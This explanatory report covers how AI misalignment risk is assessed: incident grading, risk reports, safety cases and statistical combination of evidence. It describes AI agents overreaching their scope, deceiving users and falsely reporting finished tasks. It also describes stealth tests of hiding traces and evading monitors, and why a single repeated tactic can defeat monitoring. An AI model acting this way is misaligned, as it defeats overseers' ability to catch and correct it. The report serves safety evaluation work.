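Anthropic was confident that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, but much less sure that the model's stated belief was insincere. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, or that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task.

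On this evidence, the best explanation for Opus 4.7's attack is carelessness about permission. Mythos 5's behaviour fits pursuing the task regardless of rules, and its early answers leave open the possibility that it knowingly risked harm. The internal research model's behaviour falls between acting on a false belief and biased pursuit of the task, because it made a real effort to check but favoured the answer that let it continue.

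Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and later answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. This ranking is odd after the July error, since both depend on the model describing itself accurately. The reruns deserve more weight on the question of motive, particularly the comparisons between edited and unedited versions, which are less affected by mistakes made by the language models that graded them.

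### How METR graded 44 incidents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists the 44 cases collected for that report, all of which METR judged clearly against the user's intention. A language model graded each case for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, which covers the steps it took to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent.

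Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None involved effective steps to disable monitors or erase logs. These counts don't show how common such incidents are, because METR chose 18 of the cases from its own tests as the most interesting and took most of the others from companies' public reports. Overall, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

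The tiers measure how serious an incident was, not whether it was a mistake. An evaluator can grade an agent's overreach only after deciding that it acted "knowingly", which is the disputed point in the Mythos 5 case. METR acknowledges that public accounts often contain too little information to grade an incident easily.

There is also no common standard for what companies must reveal. They could redact non-public information from the Frontier Risk Report or withdraw without public notice, and METR called for clearer rules on disclosure to assessors and the public. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR later also urged companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would examine how the agent's reasoning developed, whether it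 deceived people and whether it would have done worse in other circumstances. These changes would make incidents easier to compare, but evaluators would still need to agree on how much evidence shows that an agent acted knowingly.

### Do words such as "intent" and "deception" fit?

Some researchers use words such as "scheming" and "deceptive" because they describe behaviour that matters for safety. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals and looks for it in real-world incidents, partly because behaviour in staged tests may not occur elsewhere. On this view, an agent that hides its actions from its overseers is deceptive whatever its inner life is like, and a milder word would understate the danger.

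Others worry that such words claim more than the evidence supports. Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that harmful behaviour in staged tests doesn't show that released models are malicious or have lasting goals opposed to human control. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

Words like "deception" and "knowingly" are easier to justify when an evaluator defines them by behaviour. METR's definition of deception does this fairly well, because evaluators can check a log for lies to a user or erased evidence. "Knowingly" is harder to define. When Anthropic strengthened the evidence that the network was real, Mythos 5's statements changed but its actions hardly did. It knew the target might be real if knowing means being able to say so, but not if knowing means acting accordingly. Reporting both results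 is more informative than answering only yes or no.

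## How are many kinds of evidence combined into a judgement of a whole model?

A company deciding whether to release a model has test results, monitoring data, incident records and the opinions of its staff, but no formula for adding them up. Some developers therefore write out an argument. A safety case starts from a claim such as "this model can't cause severe harm in this setting", divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A risk report uses the same kind of argument to estimate how large a risk is. Once the argument is on paper, outsiders can look for its weakest step. (Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a step a "defeater".)

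Such documents are new in AI. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute to a catastrophe. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the analysis took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and filled 60 pages. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a chapter on the contents, redaction and outside review of risk reports.

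### How Anthropic reached "low" in August 2026

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long and covers its models as of 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model called Model 2. Its most detailed argument is about misalignment, the danger that a model with access to an organisation's systems does catastrophic harm of its own accord. It could hide a backdoor in code, for example, or corrupt a later model's training data, or copy itself to outside computers. The evidence is of five main kinds:

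- Anthropic trained its earlier models in similar ways and saw no severe, widespread misalignment in them.
- Its researchers have trained models to be misaligned on purpose. The misbehaviour was easy to notice, and Anthropic doubts that ordinary training would produce it, though it became less sure after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.
- Tests of covert abilities measure whether a model can reason without writing its reasoning down, disguise its actions, or misbehave only when it is safe to do so.
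- Alignment assessments before release look for bad behaviour and for signs of it in the model's internal activity.
- Monitoring of the model's use inside the company should reveal harmful attempts.

The report combines this evidence by dividing the risk into parts. For each kind of misalignment,

risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

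Anthropic rates the parts in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance | Harm | Share that safeguards miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known, such as breaking rules to finish a task | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive (it would appear in many situations) | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent (it would appear only in particular situations) | Low, rated together with harm | Low, rated together with chance | Low |

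Multiplying along each row and adding the rows gives the risk from the eight pathways to harm listed in the report. Anthropic then considers misalignment that someone causes deliberately and pathways it may have overlooked, and rates the risk from each as low.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the equation an accounting identity, which is true by definition but useful only if someone can measure the parts. thezvi also points out that the ratings in the table imply a "very low" risk, and that Anthropic chose "low" because it had become more uncertain. The total could hardly have been "very low" anyway, since a sum can't be smaller than its largest part and Anthropic had rated deliberately caused misalignment as "low".

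The ratings for safeguards depend on another chain of claims: a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, many of these would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then step in. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts, half are monitored, and monitoring detects 30% of those. Each attempt has a 15% chance of detection, so the chance that all 20 go unnoticed is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. But this assumes the attempts are independent. If the model uses one tactic throughout and the monitor can't recognise it, all 20 will go unnoticed. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice, because models in its cybersecurity tests had unintended access to the real internet and the company discovered this only in a later review.

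### What does "very low" commit a company to?

Anthropic has used similar phrases for about a year:

| Date | Models | Verdict on misalignment risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Models in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
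| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Low" in the summary, later corrected to "very low" |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The June entry corrects an editing error. The executive summary of the system card (the document that describes a model and its test results) gave the alignment risk as "low", while a later section gave it as "very low". On 25 June, Anthropic changed the summary to "very low". The mistake was easy to miss because neither phrase implies a figure that a reader could compare. Less than two months later, the official verdict on the same model was "low".

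The phrases have an order, with "low" worse than "very low", and Anthropic explained the change by pointing to the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. They also have a defined scope, which excludes honest mistakes by the model and deliberate misuse by people. But they don't commit Anthropic to a probability. One reader might take "very low" to mean less than 1% and another less than one in 10,000, and Anthropic could defend the phrase to both.

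It is also unclear what event the probability would refer to. In its April report, Anthropic said it was most concerned about model actions that make a later catastrophe much more likely, for example by a proportional increase of at least 50%. If the chance of a global catastrophe from AI were 2%, an action that raised it to 3% would count. "Very low" then means a small chance of an action that greatly raises the chance of catastrophe, and nobody can check that estimate against events.

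A change in the wording of a judgement also doesn't lead to any obvious response. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't plan to release Model 2 but wasn't slowing development broadly.

### How outside reviewers weighed Google DeepMind's case

In a 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm by scheming. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on tests of both abilities, so DeepMind concluded that the model couldn't cause such harm even if it was misaligned.

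Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months reviewing this argument. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether it was more to be expected if the claim was true than if it was false. This is the idea behind the likelihood ratio, but they answered in words, on a five-step scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation". They judged the evidence under three headings:

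| Heading | Stealth | Situational awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy validity: do the tests measure the ability? | Moderate | Weak |
| Performance: did the model really do badly on them? | Moderate | Moderate |
| Transfer: does it follow that the model lacks the ability in real use? | Weak | Weak |

Some of the stealth tests were fairly informative. In one, the model had to do something subversive and then remove the traces. In another, it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor wouldn't detect it. A very stealthy model should do well at both, so Gemini's failures are evidence that it isn't one. A third test was less informative because it required a long plan, so a model could also fail it by being bad at planning.

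In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to realise that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file, so Barrett and colleagues didn't count the tests as eleven separate pieces of evidence. Most of the tests also took place in a single session. A model might learn about its situation from stored memories or from documents that people give it, and these tests wouldn't show that.

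The same failures can therefore support a narrow claim much better than a broad one. Suppose a model with no tendency to change configuration files fails the tests 95% of the time, and a model with that tendency fails them 20%. Failure then favours the narrow claim, that the model lacks this tendency, by 0.95 ÷ 0.20, or nearly 5 to 1. But a model that becomes aware of its situation in some other way might fail the tests 70% of the time. For the broad claim, that the model lacks situational awareness in real use, the ratio is only 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1.

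Those figures are invented, and the reviewers chose not to publish any of their own. They thought the probabilities would be highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. More precise arithmetic also wouldn't resolve the main disagreements, which were about what the tests measured and whether the test results applied to real use. The two people who did the weighing found that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but they didn't find its results directly useful.

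Barrett and colleagues also disputed the premise that severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Nobody in either case was hiding anything. The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both cases count against the claim in DeepMind's diagram, which covers any severe harm from a misaligned model. They don't refute the narrower claim that *scheming* requires stealth, because both were accidents.

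The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's natural bias towards finding it safe. They also judged the case by the standards of a release decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or had written it as research. DeepMind had already listed many of the weaknesses itself. Some of the criticism may therefore be harsher than the document deserves, but whatever the document was for, failing these tests doesn't show that the system lacks the ability in real use.

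### The case for numerical confidence

Words such as "weak" and "moderate" can hide disagreement. Two reviewers may both call some evidence weak when one means a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and the other means 3. Unlike an adjective, a probability can also be weighed against the harm from a false alarm and the harm from a miss.

One way to combine the evidence into a number is a Bayesian network, a diagram with a box for each claim or piece of evidence and arrows showing which boxes influence which. Each box has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the boxes that point to it. When new evidence arrives, software uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities throughout the diagram.

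A simple network for DeepMind's stealth argument might have three conditions, one for each of the reviewers' headings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the tests measure stealth, a 90% chance that the poor scores are genuine and a 50% chance that the result carries over to real use. If these are independent, the probability that the argument works is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 36%. The network shows where more work would help. Raising confidence in the scores from 90% to 99% increases that probability only to 40%, but raising confidence that the result carries over from 50% to 80% increases it to 58%.

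However, 36% is the chance that the argument works, and the model might lack stealth even if the argument fails. The network must therefore also include the probability that the model lacks stealth if the argument fails. If that probability is 60%, the claim's overall probability is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.6, or 74%. If it is 20%, the overall probability is 49%. The tests provide no evidence about which value to use, although the choice changes the result by 25 percentage points.

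Larger networks need many more probabilities. A claim that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions requires 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of them. Engineers can reduce the number by assuming that the conditions act separately, but that may be the assumption in doubt. A network also can't include a danger that nobody has thought of.

Many of the numbers have to come from experts, and structured elicitation is a method for collecting them. In a common version, each expert privately gives an estimate with reasons, sees the others' estimates and reasons, and then revises. Some versions give more weight to experts who did well on practice questions with known answers. Barrett and colleagues similarly recommend that reviewers make individual assessments before discussing them as a group, to reduce groupthink.

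After eliciting experts' estimates, evaluators still have to decide how to combine them. If five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.2%, 1%, 2% and 10%, the median is 1% and the average is 2.7%, with three-quarters of the average coming from one expert. Practice questions are of limited use, because there are no past AI catastrophes to ask about, and an expert who is good at predicting test scores may be bad at predicting disasters. Experts who have all read the same reports may also make the same mistakes.

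So the reviewers had good reasons to distrust a single figure. But numbers are more useful for finding the assumption that matters most than for stating a final probability. The reviewers could have published a few calculations under different assumptions, as in the example above, to show readers how much the result depended on transfer.

### Ten passed tests and one shared assumption

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that developers could badly overestimate a model's safety even if every study they rely on is correct. The error could arise when people combine the studies. Each study has some uncertainty, and these uncertainties are correlated because the studies use similar methods and make the same assumptions. Lines of evidence can therefore fail together, much as judges can make the same mistakes.

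Suppose a model passes ten safety tests, and each pass is three times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one. If the tests are independent, the evidence favours safety by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. An evaluator who began with a 20% chance that the model was unsafe would lower that chance to about one in 240,000.

But all ten tests might assume that the model doesn't know it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this is wrong, and that an unsafe model would then pass every test as easily as a safe one. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a safe model always pass:

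1. If the assumption holds, an unsafe model passes each test with probability 1/3, and all ten with probability 1/59,049.
2. If the assumption fails, an unsafe model passes all ten for certain.
3. Overall, an unsafe model passes all ten with probability 0.9 × 1/59,049 + 0.1 × 1, or just over 0.1.
4. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 ÷ 0.1, or about 10 to 1.

The evaluator's 20% falls to 2.4%, which is thousands of times higher than the answer that assumed independence. Most of the tests add very little:

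| Tests passed | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of shared failure | Ratio with a 1% chance of shared failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 27 | 7.5 | 21 |
| 5 | 243 | 9.6 | 71 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 10 | 100 |

A hundred more tests of the same kind would leave the ratio at 10. One more piece of evidence that was also three times as likely if the model is safe, but didn't depend on the shared assumption, would raise it to 30. Checking the assumption would help even more if it reduced the chance of failure from 10% to 1%, since the ratio would then rise to 100. The 10% is a judgement, and an evaluator may have little to base it on, but leaving it out of the calculation is the same as setting it to zero.

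Bowkis and colleagues think the problem will get worse as AI agents do more of the safety research. Copies of one model share their training and may share blind spots. They could also produce more studies than people can check for hidden connections. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some may be mistakes that no human would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors, but here people might not discover one until a misaligned model is already in use.

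The paper warns about what could happen, and doesn't show that any published assessment is wrong by a particular amount. Still, Anthropic's reports have the structure it describes. The April report separately estimates how likely a model is to attempt harm and how likely an attempt is to succeed, and Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent". But both estimates use the tests of covert abilities as evidence. If those tests are wrong, the model may be both hiding bad intentions and able to get past the monitors.

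The August report relies on the same tests for its claim that models probably lack strong covert abilities. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Invented figures show how much that could matter. Suppose that, if models lack these abilities, there is a 1% chance of unnoticed, pervasive misalignment and a 20% chance that safeguards fail to contain it, for a risk of 0.2%. If models have the abilities, suppose the chances are 5% and 80%, for a risk of 4%. With a 10% chance that models have them, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 4%, or 0.58%. That is almost three times the risk if models lack the abilities, and about 70% of it comes from the case that the report describes as unlikely.

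A shared assumption can also be so basic that nobody checks it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon were inactive in contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic wrote its February risk report during that time. Better tests of the filters would not have revealed the problem, because the filters weren't running in those chats.

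### Sixteen employees as evidence

Anthropic's reports also cover the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe by automating research and speeding up dangerous technologies. The February *Risk Report* (2026) rated this risk as very low. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work were no longer informative because Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on them, so the rating depended mainly on the survey in which 16 employees judged whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

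METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The lowest answer to the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 40% would choose it, and so would one who thought it was 0.1%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen it, the result would have been equally compatible with a very low risk and a rather high one.

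The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the key question appeared in a table of abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR saw summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations and had no reason to think the pressure in them was strong. But Anthropic had contacted only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the follow-up could move the result only towards lower risk.

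One of the five still didn't answer the question directly, so Anthropic's statement that nobody believed the model met the threshold was inaccurate. Fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say.

METR also thought the survey measured the wrong thing. If AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction of research, it wouldn't have replaced the researchers, but progress might still become dangerously fast.

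METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. Its own tests suggested this, and after months of public use there were no credible reports that the model had automated an important field of research. A conclusion can be right even though the argument for it is inadequate, so METR graded the two separately. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance". (Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review, but METR reports that it made no redactions.)

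The question has since shifted from whether AI can replace researchers to how much it speeds them up. Anthropic's policy now sets a threshold at roughly twice the pace of research without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

In November, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, so the pace may or may not have doubled. In METR's informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. They were estimating their own productivity, not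 the company's rate of progress, but an evaluator who had only the polls might have greatly overestimated the acceleration.

People read these findings differently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish was more cautious in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreeing with many of METR's conclusions but saying it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. McCandlish also accepted that Anthropic's extensive redactions made METR's findings harder for others to check.

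Also in November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold. The threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration, and the company based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.
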